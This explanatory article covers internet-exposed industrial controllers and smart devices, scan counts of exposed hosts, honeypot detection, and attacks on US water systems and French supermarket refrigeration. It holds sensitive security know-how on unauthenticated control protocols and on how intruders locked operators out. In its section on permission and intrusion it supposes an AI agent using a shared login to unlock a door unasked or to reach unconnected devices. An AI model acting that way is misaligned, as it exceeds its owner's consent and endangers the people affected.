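# Internet-connected devices and industrial controllers that AI agents can operate

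## What makes a machine operable from a distance?

Internet-connected devices and industrial controllers are small computers that read sensors, control physical equipment and accept commands over a network. They run home heating and door locks, ventilation in office buildings, pumps at waterworks and machines on factory lines. Commands can come from a person with a phone, a scheduled program or an AI agent. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and acts over many steps by calling software tools.

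Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, and information technology (IT) for ordinary office computing. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, counts building automation, transport systems, door-access systems and industrial control systems (ICS) as OT. An ICS consists of the controllers, screens and supervisory software that run an industrial process.

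### Two commands, followed to the end

Nearly every such machine works through a control loop. A sensor measures something, such as a temperature or a water level, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and calculates a signal for an actuator, such as a valve, motor, relay, heater or lock, which turns the signal into a physical change. The loop then repeats, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST.

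The owner of a flat at 17 degrees can use a phone app on the train home to set the thermostat to 21. The app usually sends the new setting to a server run by the thermostat's maker, rather than directly to the thermostat, along with proof that the owner has logged in. The thermostat keeps a connection open to the same server and receives the setting through it. The owner changes only this stored set point, and the thermostat controls the heater locally. Because its sensor reads 17, the thermostat closes a relay that starts the heater, then opens the relay when the temperature reaches 21.

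At a water utility, an operator who wants more water in a storage tank before the morning peak raises the tank's set point, or target level, on a screen called a human-machine interface (HMI). SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software, which collects readings from scattered sites and sends commands back to them, transmits the new set point to the pumping station by radio, cable, telephone line or satellite. There, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer running a program written for that plant, stores the set point, reads the tank level and starts the pump motor. The control server polls its field controllers at regular intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, so the operator soon sees the level rise.

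Both commands needed write access, the ability to change a device's settings, outputs or program. Read access only reveals the device's state. *A.4 Data model*, from the machine-to-machine communication standards body oneM2M, describes the four tables that hold data in a device using Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol. Two are read-only and hold data such as temperature readings or switch positions. The other two are writable, and a message that changes an entry in them can switch equipment on.

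Write access also varies in how much control it gives. A new set point changes the control loop's target, a direct write to an output moves the actuator at least briefly, and a new program replaces the loop.

### Addresses, ports and proof of identity

An internet address is a number that lets the network deliver a message to one machine, or to a router with several machines behind it. A port is a second number that identifies which program on the receiving machine should handle the message; a controller may serve a web page on one port and accept control commands on another. A control protocol is the agreed format of those commands. Modbus is used in every industry, BACnet in building automation, DNP3 in North American water and electricity, and S7 in Siemens controllers. Authentication verifies that a sender is who it claims to be, usually with a password or a cryptographic key.

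An exposed host is an internet address at which a device or its control service responds to anyone who connects. Finding one takes little skill because companies such as Shodan and Censys query addresses and ports across the internet and sell searchable databases of the replies. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, searched Shodan's database for fifteen industrial protocols and found that many devices reveal detailed identifying information, including the version of their internal software. They also showed that software can identify exposed operator screens from screenshots, which once required a person to look at each image.

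Many industrial protocols have no authentication. On Modbus, any device that can reach the controller over the network can read its data or write to it. The reason is mostly historical. Modbus began as a format for messages on a serial cable, and the later version carries much the same messages over ordinary network equipment. Early control systems were isolated and ran on specialised hardware, so anyone sending messages was very likely already inside the plant, and designers focused on reliability.

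Secure versions of these protocols have existed for more than two decades, according to a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) statement quoted by MeriTalk in February 2026. Few plants use them. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports the reasons that operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food gave CISA. Upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did. Some protective messages in electrical substations must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that cryptographic checks on older processors would take too long. They also worried that an expired certificate, the digital document used to verify a device's identity, could cause critical safety messages to be dropped.

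NIST puts the life of industrial control equipment at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, while Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, a survey for the security company Bitsight, puts it at 20 to 30. By the longer estimate, a controller installed without authentication in 2010 could still be running in the 2030s. Newer protocols help only if someone turns on their security features. OPC UA supports encryption and certificates, but Umbelino reports that many exposed servers run it with the security setting at "None".

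### Four ways in

A machine is most directly operable from a distance when it answers on a public internet address. Rodda and Mavroudis include an easily overlooked variant in which only the controller's operator screen has a public address, and anyone who opens the screen can command the machine through it. Few owners knowingly expose their equipment this way. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* traces such misconfigurations to routine operations, to the contractors who install or manage the system, and to manufacturers' default settings. Scans find at least tens of thousands of exposed industrial devices, and the count depends on the scanning method.

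Most household devices take their commands from the maker's cloud service. A home router normally shares one public address among all the devices in the house and drops incoming connections that none of them started, so a scan of that address won't find the thermostat. An agent can reach it through the owner's account, the maker's servers, or another device already on the home network. The account gives access to one home, while the maker's servers may give access to every unit sold.

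NIST describes a similar arrangement in industry, where a "platform tier", often in the cloud, receives commands from business applications and forwards them to equipment on site. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries, recommends that all connections start from inside the plant. An outside technician would connect to an intermediary system, which relays and records the session. This removes the open port, but the intermediary then needs protection.

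A third group of devices sits behind a company's office network. An intruder enters through an office computer or a remote-access service, then looks for a machine connected to both the office network and the devices' network, such as the workstation on which engineers write controller programs, and sends commands from there. This takes several steps, and any of them can fail or set off an alarm.

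Some devices have no network link, so a person must operate them at the panel. Software elsewhere can affect such a device only by persuading or paying that person, or by being carried in on a laptop or memory stick, in which case nobody can control the software in real time. But devices described as isolated may still be connected. NIST notes that remote field sites often have a modem or a separate connection for repairs, and NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link may be part of a plant's network edge without appearing on any diagram.

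### The layered plant network

The layout of a plant's networks determines how many systems an intruder on the office network must get through to reach the controllers. The usual way to describe that layout is the Purdue model, developed at Purdue University in the early 1990s, which sorts equipment into levels by function. The water utility's equipment would fall roughly as follows.

| Level | What sits there | At the water utility |
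|---|---|---|
| 5 | Services for the whole enterprise | Company data centre |
| 4 | Office network at one site | Email and billing |
| 3 | Systems for running the whole site | Records of past readings; engineers' workstations |
| 2 | Supervision of a process | SCADA software and operator screens |
| 1 | Controllers | The PLC at the pumping station |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump motor, valves |

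The most important boundary is between levels 3 and 4, where the plant network meets the office network. Plants once had no connection across this boundary, an arrangement called an air gap. Demand for live production data has since made true air gaps rare, and plants now tend to use firewalls, which block all traffic except what their rules allow. A buffer network between the firewalls, called the demilitarised zone (DMZ), holds traffic from either side for inspection. NIST recommends rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that no office computer can connect directly to a controller.

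SANS's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*, from a security training organisation, notes that devices at lower levels have more access to the critical process but fewer protections of their own, so they depend on the layers above. A PLC with a public address loses that protection because anyone on the internet can send messages directly to it at level 1.

The model was never meant as a security design, and specialists disagree about how well it still fits. In a 2019 debate that SANS recounts, Brad Hegrat argued that the merging of office and plant networks had made it obsolete. Joel Langill conceded that the network architecture was probably obsolete but defended the layers as a record of how the parts should work together. Hegrat is partly right, because a controller that sends data straight to a cloud platform skips several levels by design. But the model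 still works as a description of which systems control which others inside a plant.

### Five conditions for a physical effect

An open connection is not enough for a distant program to make a physical change that lasts. Five conditions must hold.

1. The program can reach the device: its messages arrive, by one of the routes above.
2. It can identify the device, at least well enough to know what kind of machine is answering.
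3. The device accepts write access from it.
4. The actuator matters physically, so that moving it changes something people care about.
5. The effect lasts until someone intervenes. The device's own loop, a schedule or a safety system does not undo it first.

If a security camera has a public internet address and still uses its factory password, a program can reach it, recognise the model from its reply and change its settings. But its only actuator, if it has one, is a small motor that turns the lens, so the camera has little physical importance even when an intruder controls it completely. It may still be worth taking over for its pictures or as part of a botnet, a set of compromised devices that one operator controls.

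The thermostat is nearly the opposite. The heating it controls matters, especially in a cold winter, and a changed set point can last for hours, but a stranger's program can neither find it by scanning nor reach it. For a program with the owner's login, the thermostat meets all of the first four conditions, because the account lists the device by name and accepts new settings. The change then lasts until someone at home turns the dial or the next entry in the heating schedule takes over.

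The pump can fall anywhere between the other two devices. With no network link, it fails the first condition, even though it matters more than the other two combined. If its PLC instead answers Modbus requests on a public address, a program can reach it and write to it, but can only partly identify it. The reply may give the maker and model, but not which entry in the PLC's tables belongs to the pump or what the plant does when the pump stops. This process knowledge is much harder to get than an address.

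A change to the pump may also not last. Many PLCs recalculate their outputs on every cycle, so a motor that an outsider switches off directly can restart almost at once. A new set point or program stays in effect, but an operator may still notice the falling level and switch to manual control, or independent safety equipment may activate.

### Permission and intrusion

All five conditions can be met whether or not the sender has a right to act. Permitted access is control that the owner has granted, for instance by linking an AI agent to a home-automation account or giving it a login to a building's ventilation system. Intrusion is control gained without the owner's consent. If a protocol lacks authentication, an authorized user and an intruder can send identical messages, and the pump will start in response to either.

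Authentication makes it more likely that whoever operates a device has the owner's permission, but doesn't guarantee it. Someone who logs in with a stolen password is still an intruder, regardless of what the device's log records. The software also may not enforce the limits of the owner's consent. An agent with permission to run the heating may have a login that also opens the front door, because both devices use the same account. If the agent unlocks the door without being asked, it hasn't broken into anything, but it has gone beyond what the owner agreed to. It becomes an intruder if it uses its access to the home network to get into a device that the owner never connected to it.

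An intruder has to find a reachable device, identify it and get past its protections, if any. An agent with permission starts with all of that done, and often has a list of devices labelled in plain words. The remaining factors are the physical importance of the actuator and how soon somebody notices.

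## How many industrial controllers answer on the public internet?

An intruder must first find a device that answers. Several companies and research teams scan the whole internet for such devices and publish their totals. Recent totals for industrial equipment range from about 68,000 to about 180,000. Much of that difference arises because the teams counted different things, and none of the totals measures how many controllers a stranger could operate.

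### How an internet-wide scan works

IPv4, the most common type of internet address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a program to try them all. The program sends a short message to one port at each address. Most addresses don't reply. When one does, the program stores the reply, known as a banner, and later repeats the process on other ports. *France's Supermarket Fridges Were Vulnerable Online for Months* (2026), by IPinfo, a company that sells data about internet addresses, describes a weekly scan of this kind over the ports that websites normally use.

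The scanning company then matches each reply to a protocol or product. A reply in the Modbus format suggests a device that uses Modbus, and a web page with a product's name suggests that product. This step requires judgement. Rodda and Mavroudis had to write their own searches of Shodan's database because it offers no direct query for many industrial services. They searched by the port a protocol normally uses or by identifying words in the reply, so they could easily miss a controller that used an unusual port or whose reply lacked those words.

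Subscribers search stored replies from earlier scans, so they never need to contact the devices themselves. Some countries permit this kind of scanning for security research, while others restrict or ban it.

### The counts side by side

Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), a preview of the scanning company's yearly report, gives an average of about 134,000 hosts running industrial control services in early 2026, roughly 4% more than the approximately 129,000 in 2024. Censys (2026) repeated the total when it released the full report on 14 October.

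Censys' *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024) gives a higher figure than the company's later one, but it counted services, meaning programs that answer on a port. A single host counts as two services if it is a controller that answers in two industrial protocols.

| Source | Period | Unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Published 2025 | Devices in Shodan's database, 15 protocols | 68,243 |
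| Umbelino, for Bitsight | 2025 | Unique addresses per month, 15 protocols | About 180,000 |
| Censys | 2024 | Services | Over 145,000 |
| Censys | 2024 | Hosts | About 129,000 |
| Censys | Early 2026 | Hosts, on average | About 134,000 |

The change from services to hosts is easy to overlook. SecurityWeek's *ICS Security* reported the 145,000 services as "systems". Censys's two host counts show a rise of 5,000, but comparing the 145,000 services with the 134,000 hosts of 2026 would wrongly suggest a fall of 11,000. The American figures, more than 48,000 services in 2024 and just over 40,000 hosts in 2026, aren't directly comparable either.

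### Why the totals disagree

Bitsight and Rodda and Mavroudis each searched for fifteen protocols, but only nine appear on both lists. Only Bitsight searched for Niagara FOX, a system for managing large commercial buildings. According to Umbelino, Niagara FOX and Modbus together account for about half of Bitsight's total, or some 90,000 addresses, which is more than Rodda and Mavroudis found across all their protocols.

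The lists also include entries that barely count as controllers. One of Bitsight's fifteen entries is a program that runs on ordinary computers and monitors their backup batteries. One entry on the Rodda team's list is a format used by ships' navigation receivers, which do not control pumps or valves.

Many industrial devices have only temporary addresses, which inflates the totals because scans can't match a device's new address to its old one. A pump controller that got a new address every week would appear once in a one-day scan, about four times in a monthly count of unique addresses and 52 times in a yearly count. Umbelino prefers monthly to yearly figures for this reason, but a monthly figure still counts some devices more than once. His country figures also count an address once for each protocol, so a controller that supports both BACnet and Modbus can count twice, and he says such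 controllers are not hard to find. The worldwide total also double-counts these controllers if it is calculated the same way.

Other errors make the totals too low, because one address can lead to many machines. Bitsight's list includes adapters that link old equipment to a network through a serial cable, and gateways that connect to a whole building's control wiring. An exposed operator screen may also let someone operate several controllers that have no public address.

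Some equipment can be reached only through a web page or a remote desktop, so a search limited to industrial protocols misses it. One example is StoreView, a web dashboard for supermarket refrigeration controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. IPinfo found 2,528 of these dashboards on 6 and 7 October 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *France* (2026) reports that Censys found 2,991 on 11 October. The totals differed by nearly a fifth even though the dashboard has a distinctive front page. The difference came from France, where IPinfo found 1,331 and Censys found 1,825, while their counts for the rest of the world were 1,197 and 1,166. IPinfo tried only the usual web ports, so it may have missed more dashboards in France because installers there used other ports more often.

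### Decoys among the devices

Every count includes honeypots, which are decoys that imitate real devices to record who attacks them. Shodan tags the ones it recognises. Rodda and Mavroudis examined tagged devices by hand and found they resembled well-known honeypot software. They therefore treat the number of tagged devices as a lower bound on honeypots, since a new or carefully built decoy would pass as real.

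*Time-to-Lie* (Williams, Edwards and Gardiner, 2024) applied another test to devices that presented themselves as Siemens controllers. Every internet packet carries a counter, called time to live, that drops by one at each router. Its starting value depends on the sender's operating system, and is normally 64 for Linux and 128 for Windows. For the six Siemens models the researchers checked, it was 30, 60 or 255.

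The researchers estimated the starting time-to-live (TTL) value of each device's reply. Each router lowers this value by one, so they added the number of routers along the route to the value left on arrival. A reply that arrives with 52 left after 12 routers started at about 64, the usual value on Linux. A supposed Siemens controller that sends such a reply is probably a Linux computer running honeypot software.

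The counter test gave usable results for 5,141 devices. Its results matched Shodan's tags for 3,176 of them, including 2,811 that both methods classified as real controllers. In most of the other cases, about 1,500, the test indicated a honeypot where Shodan's tags indicated a real controller. The test classified more than a third of the sample as honeypots, compared with about 15% under Shodan's tags.

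Neither share applies to the whole internet, because Williams and colleagues added known honeypots to their sample. The agreement between the two imperfect methods isn't a detection rate either, because nobody had independently confirmed what most of the devices were.

The counter test probably overstates the number of decoys. One common Siemens series starts its counter at 60, only four below Linux's 64, and the reconstructed value may be off by a few steps because the routes out and back can differ in length. A real controller behind a cellular modem could also look like a Linux machine, because the modem may answer the test message itself. The researchers checked 629 of the disputed devices by hand and found few signs of honeypot software, and some of the addresses belonged to mobile providers. But they also found 64 decoys with obvious honeypot signatures that Shodan had not tagged, which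 supports the Rodda team's view of the tags.

Censys first published a total of about 138,000 hosts for 2026, which eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (2026) reported. In a note dated 27 August, Censys (2026) explained that it had lowered the total to 134,000 after inspecting the hosts further and excluding some that were probably not real industrial devices. The correction of about 4,000 hosts is nearly as large as the increase of 5,000 that Censys reports since 2024, so that increase could easily be a measurement error.

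### Finding the owners

About 70% of the exposed hosts (some 94,000) are on consumer and mobile networks. Censys found that this share had barely changed in two and a half years. Much of the equipment is in substations, pump houses and remote well sites, where a mobile connection may be the only practical one.

When a controller is connected through a cellular modem, it is hard to warn whoever runs it. Normally a researcher, a national response team or a manufacturer finds an exposed device, works out who runs it and tells them. Public registration records list the organisation that holds each block of addresses, so if a water utility holds its own block, the records name the utility. For a controller behind a cellular modem, they usually name the phone company, and Censys points out that the phone company has no authority over the device's settings.

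Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that Verizon's mobile network carries 10% of the exposed industrial hosts that Censys found and 27.5% of the exposed operator screens. A carrier presumably knows who pays for each modem and could warn that customer, but the customer may be a contractor rather than the plant.

A device's reply seldom identifies its owner. Censys' *Research Report*, an earlier study of exposure in the United States, found that industrial protocols rarely reveal anything about the operation using them. Operator screens and web interfaces often display a location or other identifying details, which makes them easier to trace than bare controllers but also helps intruders choose a target.

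Owners may not know that they have anything to fix. In July 2026, after attacks on American water systems, CISA warned that operators, vendors or contractors may have installed unrecorded modems that routine security scans don't cover. In a similar case, the head of the French supermarket chain Coopérative U said that its stores had got their Danfoss system through their refrigeration contractors rather than buying it from Danfoss, according to IPinfo.

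Exposure can fall quickly once owners find out about it. On the night of 11 October 2026, intruders disrupted refrigeration in hundreds of French supermarkets, and the press named the manufacturer. In three days, the number of StoreView dashboards visible in France fell by 71%, from 1,825 to 537, according to Censys data reported by Infosecurity Magazine. In other countries it fell only from 1,166 to 966. Old and new software versions disappeared in France at about the same rate, so Censys concluded that operators there were disconnecting the dashboards rather than updating them.

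So most of these stores could manage without a public dashboard, at least for a few days. Staying disconnected for longer may be harder. France's national cybersecurity agency told operators to check their insurance terms before they cut off the data their controllers send to refrigeration contractors.

### Where they are, and which way the numbers are moving

North America has 38% of the exposed hosts in Censys's count, Europe 32% and Asia 25%. The United States alone has 32%, more than four times the share of Turkey, which comes second with fewer than 10,000 hosts. A device isn't always in the country where it appears to be, since its owner can route its connection through a cloud provider or a private network elsewhere.

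The American lead is larger for some makers. VPN Central's *Censys warns 5,219 Rockwell and Allen-Bradley PLCs are exposed* (2026) reports on 5,219 hosts whose responses identified them as products of Rockwell Automation, a large American manufacturer, or its Allen-Bradley brand. About three quarters of them (3,891) were in the United States.

Large industrial economies have more equipment to expose, so raw totals make small countries look safer. Umbelino tries to correct for this by dividing each country's exposed addresses by its industrial energy use. Britain has about 2,600 exposed addresses and Portugal 1,100, but on Bitsight's energy figures Britain has roughly 3 per terawatt-hour and Portugal 13. The United States, China, Russia and Japan drop towards the bottom of the ranking, and Lithuania has by far the highest rate. Umbelino calls the measure coarse. A few steelworks can use as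 much energy as thousands of small workshops, so countries with a lot of heavy industry may look safer than they are.

Europe is the only region where Censys reports a clear decline, from 36.5% of the world total in 2024 to 32% in early 2026. Applied to the totals for those years, the shares imply a drop from about 47,000 hosts to 43,000, while Asia rose from about 28,000 to 33,500. Europe's decline is smaller if measured from the 35% share that SecurityWeek reported from Censys's 2024 count of services.

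Censys suggests that European rules such as NIS2, an EU-wide cybersecurity directive, may have contributed to the decline, but cautions that its data cannot establish a cause. The decline doesn't fit a Europe-wide cause very well, because France, Italy and Belgium account for about 85% of it. In Bitsight's 2025 data, exposed Modbus addresses rose 86% in Portugal, also an EU member, from the first half of the year to the second. They fell 42% in Belgium, and Umbelino thinks deliberate clean-up is a plausible reason.

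Local causes therefore seem more likely, and some may have nothing to do with security. For example, if a mobile carrier stopped giving its customers public addresses, thousands of devices could disappear from the scans without their owners doing anything.

Worldwide exposure has changed little. The number of addresses Bitsight found using the thirteen protocols it had followed since 2024 peaked in January 2025 and stayed near 170,000 a month for the rest of the year, below the more than 200,000 its earlier data had pointed to. In Censys's scans, exposure rose 4% in about two years, while exposed AI-related software grew 63% in nine months.

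Attacks through exposed devices seem to be growing faster than the number of such devices. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) covers a SANS survey in which 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as an initial route of attack, up from 33% in 2025. In the same survey, 39% had seen automated scanning and exploitation of such devices. Because the number of exposed devices is nearly flat, the increase probably means that more intruders are trying the same equipment or that more defenders are noticing them.

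Michael Hoffman argues in the survey report that obscurity no longer protects devices because of AI-enabled scanning. AI can be only part of the reason, because scanning services have let anyone with a subscription search for obscure devices since the late 2000s.

### What share of all controllers is exposed?

Calculating the share of controllers that are exposed requires the number in service, which is hard to obtain even for one country. Umbelino turned to energy use because he found no suitable total. If 10 million controllers were in service worldwide, 134,000 exposed hosts would come to 1.3%, or 0.13% if there were 100 million.

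Help Net Security's *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (2026) reports that the security company Claroty analysed more than 45 million devices of every kind, including game consoles and cars, at over 30,000 hospitals, factories and other critical sites. If a tenth of those devices were controllers, the number of exposed hosts worldwide would equal about 3% of the controllers in that inventory, and a smaller share of all controllers.

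On that assumption, at most a few per cent of controllers are exposed. But the figure of one-tenth is a guess, and if only one device in a hundred were a controller, the exposed share could be much larger. The 134,000 hosts also include equipment other than controllers, so even a reliable worldwide total would give only a rough percentage.

### What a scan can establish

To cause a lasting physical effect, a program needs a device that it can reach and identify, that lets the program write to it, that controls something important, and that stays in its changed state. A scan directly tests only whether a device can be reached, at one moment and from the scanner's own location. It can therefore miss a device whose firewall blocks known scanning companies but lets other visitors through.

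Devices are easier to identify on some protocols than on others. About a fifth of the Modbus devices that Rodda and Mavroudis found returned identifying information, and many of those gave only the maker's name. Nearly all devices using EtherNet/IP, a protocol common in factory machinery, returned their make and model. This information can also be false, as it is with the honeypots.

Reputable scanners don't test write access, because writing to a stranger's controller could start or stop a machine. Analysts infer write access instead. The inference is fairly strong for Modbus, which has no authentication, and weaker for EtherNet/IP, because Shodan's data didn't show whether owners had turned on the optional security features.

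Known software flaws can also let an intruder gain control. The Rodda team found about 1,200 Rockwell controllers of one model still running software with a serious flaw made public in January 2018. More than 80% of the hosts Censys found also run an ordinary computing service, such as a web page or remote login, so an intruder may not need to understand the industrial protocol. Write access is probably common among the exposed hosts, but the scans don't measure it.

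Researchers mostly have to guess how important an actuator is. One of the most common products identified over Modbus was a controller that charges batteries from solar panels, and its importance depends on what the batteries power. More than half of the 40,000 American devices in Censys's earlier study used protocols associated with building control. An operator screen is much better evidence. One that Censys published was for a system of three pumps and had options to view its alarms, controls and set points.

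A scan cannot measure how long a change to a controller would last, because the controller's reply contains no information about the safety equipment or staff that might reverse the change.

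## What have intruders done with controllers left open to the internet?

Attacks give some evidence, which scans can't, of what happens when a stranger sends commands to an exposed controller. Opportunistic attackers look for devices that respond and attack whichever ones they find, unlike the makers of Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed specifically at centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Until the autumn of 2026, the best-documented opportunistic attacks mostly left water utilities without automatic control for some hours. Then an attack on French refrigeration systems spoiled food at hundreds of sites and started at least 15 fires.

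### Aliquippa, 2023

On 25 November 2023, intruders shut down a pump belonging to the water authority of Aliquippa, near Pittsburgh. The pump was in a remote station that regulates water pressure for two nearby towns, and crews switched to a manual backup, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Agency Warns that Water Utilities Are Vulnerable to Hackers* (2023).

The intruders seem to have chosen the controller for its maker, the Israeli company Unitronics. According to a joint advisory from the FBI and other agencies, the attackers targeted Unitronics equipment in several US states and other countries, and left a message on screens calling all equipment "made in Israel" a target. The agencies attributed the campaign to people affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of the Iranian armed forces, using the name CyberAv3ngers. The attackers relied on controllers that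 were connected to the internet and still had their default passwords. Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* describes the campaign as global and probably opportunistic.

CTIIC's *Recent Cyber Attacks on US Infrastructure Underscore Vulnerability of Critical US Systems* (2024), a US intelligence summary, reports that Iranian-affiliated and pro-Russian intruders got into control systems in food production, healthcare and water between November 2023 and April 2024. They manipulated equipment in only some of those cases.

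### Minnesota, July 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 7 April, the FBI, CISA and other US agencies warned that attackers were targeting internet-connected controllers (*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The agencies updated the warning on 22 July. Four days later, attacks began on more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota.

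In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, workers noticed on the morning of Monday 27 July that the well supplying the water tower was malfunctioning. At about 9.34 the town announced that its water plant was offline for an unknown reason, and by 11.25 it blamed a malicious attack on the plant's computer controls, according to IBTimes UK's *Minnesota Water Systems Targeted in 'Coordinated Cyberattack'*. The mayor told CBS News that staff cut off the compromised system, loaded a backup and had the plant running again about 90 minutes later (*U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*). McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that the recovery took a couple of hours and that workers took manual control of the pump.

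Nobody in Braham lost water. The town asked residents to use less while their supply came from the water tower, which typically holds enough for about two days. The 90-minute stoppage used about 3% of that supply. If the plant had failed on a Friday evening and nobody had noticed until Monday, the tower could have run dry.

Other towns lost automatic control but kept the water running. South St. Paul switched to manual operation early on Monday without interrupting water or wastewater service. Plymouth had communication failures at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, The Hacker News reports. Its controllers there used a cellular network to report water levels, pressure and alarms. The city had restored them by 31 July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Maple Plain declared a brief state of emergency but maintained service.

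Michigan then reported attacks on nine of its water systems. An official said all nine were operating safely, according to AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). Most of the affected utilities in Michigan and Minnesota continued operating manually, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*.

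### What a changed password and address did to a pump

The intruders usually set or changed the controllers' passwords and changed their network addresses, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a 30 July notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency. The new passwords locked out the utilities' engineers, and the new addresses cut the controllers off from the operators' screens because the supervisory software kept polling the old addresses.

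Neither change directly stops a pump. A controller that reads its own level sensor may keep filling a tank that operators can no longer monitor. But if the level reading comes from a distant tower, the controller may never receive the signal it needs to start the pump. The same thing can happen without an intruder. Edwards, a local reporter, reports that an automatic software update disabled the control computer in the town of Whitesboro. The wells stopped getting signals from the water tower, and the town issued a boil-water notice.

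The FBI and EPA similarly say that the effect varied with whether the controller monitored equipment or controlled it, which of two Rockwell models it was, what the equipment did, and whether staff could run the equipment by hand. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure.

At least one organisation noticed discrepancies in the control logic at several sites and discovered that someone had modified the controllers' program files. This is more serious than locking a controller, which usually still runs the program its engineers wrote, because an altered program can keep giving the wrong commands after the operators have regained access.

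### The boil-water notices

Official statements about boil-water notices seem to conflict. On 28 July, Minnesota's state IT agency said it knew of no active requests for residents to change how they use drinking water. Two days later, CISA (2026) wrote that attacks on controllers had led to "boil water notices and sustained manual operations".

Both statements can be true because CISA was describing the whole country. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* reports no boil-water advisories in Minnesota. On 27 July, Braham had asked people only to save water, and that request had presumably ended by the next day.

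In Georgia, the Clayton County Water Authority, outside Atlanta, issued a precautionary boil-water notice after a pump station failed during the night, and lifted it after testing the water. The authority publicly confirmed the attack on 3 August, according to The Record's *Cyberattacks on water systems expand to 12 states*, four days after CISA issued its alert. CISA wrote of "notices" in the plural, so there may have been others.

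When water pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so utilities issue a boil-water notice before testing for contamination. Ordinary failures often lead to these notices too. Star Tribune's *'Perfect storm' led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory* reports 13 in Minnesota in a single year, all because of lost pressure.

### How many water systems?

The FBI knew of incidents in at least seven states on 30 July, and by 4 August the press was reporting them in twelve. Musheno (2026) counted the attacks for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) lists the figures by state, and they add up to 55 attacks in nine states. Minnesota had 36, Michigan 9, Georgia 3 and New Jersey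 2, and five other states had one each.

In late August, CISA said that over 100 internet-exposed systems nationwide had been targeted in July. CPO Magazine reports that intruders commonly reached them through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) calls these systems utilities, but one utility can own several exposed systems. CISA's figure also counts targets, some of which may have suffered no disruption. Even 100 utilities would be less than 0.1% of the country's more than 150,000 water systems.

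Small Wars Journal suggests that Minnesota's share is large because the attackers chose the state for its prominence in that year's elections. A shared contractor seems at least as likely an explanation. The FBI and EPA noted that outside companies had set up similar network arrangements for several victims, which could let an intruder who broke into one customer's system use the same method on the next. Minnesota's IT agency also gathered and published a statewide count early, so the state's total may be more complete than those of other states.

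### France, October 2026

In October, intruders took control of refrigeration equipment at about 700 sites in France, mostly supermarkets. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026), and shops had to throw out fresh and frozen food. The supermarket chain Intermarché reported losses of "tens of millions of euros" in one day.

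The French authorities counted at least 15 fires in hacked refrigerators, and their list of victims includes small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. Security experts thought the attack had been easy. The firm behind many of the units said several were obsolete or running outdated software.

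The same intruders also targeted equipment at several small hydroelectric sites, causing disruption that the French cybersecurity agency called moderate (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). In early November, a second wave of attacks hit refrigeration at more than 100 establishments across Europe and at French blood banks. Staff moved some of the blood to other cold stores, and the attack damaged no blood products or samples.

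A refrigeration controller does nearly the same job in every shop, so an intruder can guess what its temperature setting does without studying the building. A changed setting can also go unnoticed all night because nobody is there. Six hours of heat was enough to ruin a shop's stock, which left less time to respond than Braham had with two days' water in its tower.

### Who was responsible?

Early evidence about who carried out the American attacks was thin. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, reports that a memo circulated to water companies mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence. Investigators were considering whether someone had imitated Iranian hackers. President Trump blamed Minnesota's government, not Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

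By 10 August, US intelligence agencies had blamed the IRGC for the attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). McLaughlin found on 12 August that no known Iranian group had claimed them. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, however, reports that CyberAv3ngers claimed them, but adds that Iranian groups publicise attacks whose effects may be false or exaggerated. In September, New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH's water suppliers* (2026) still described the US attribution as tentative.

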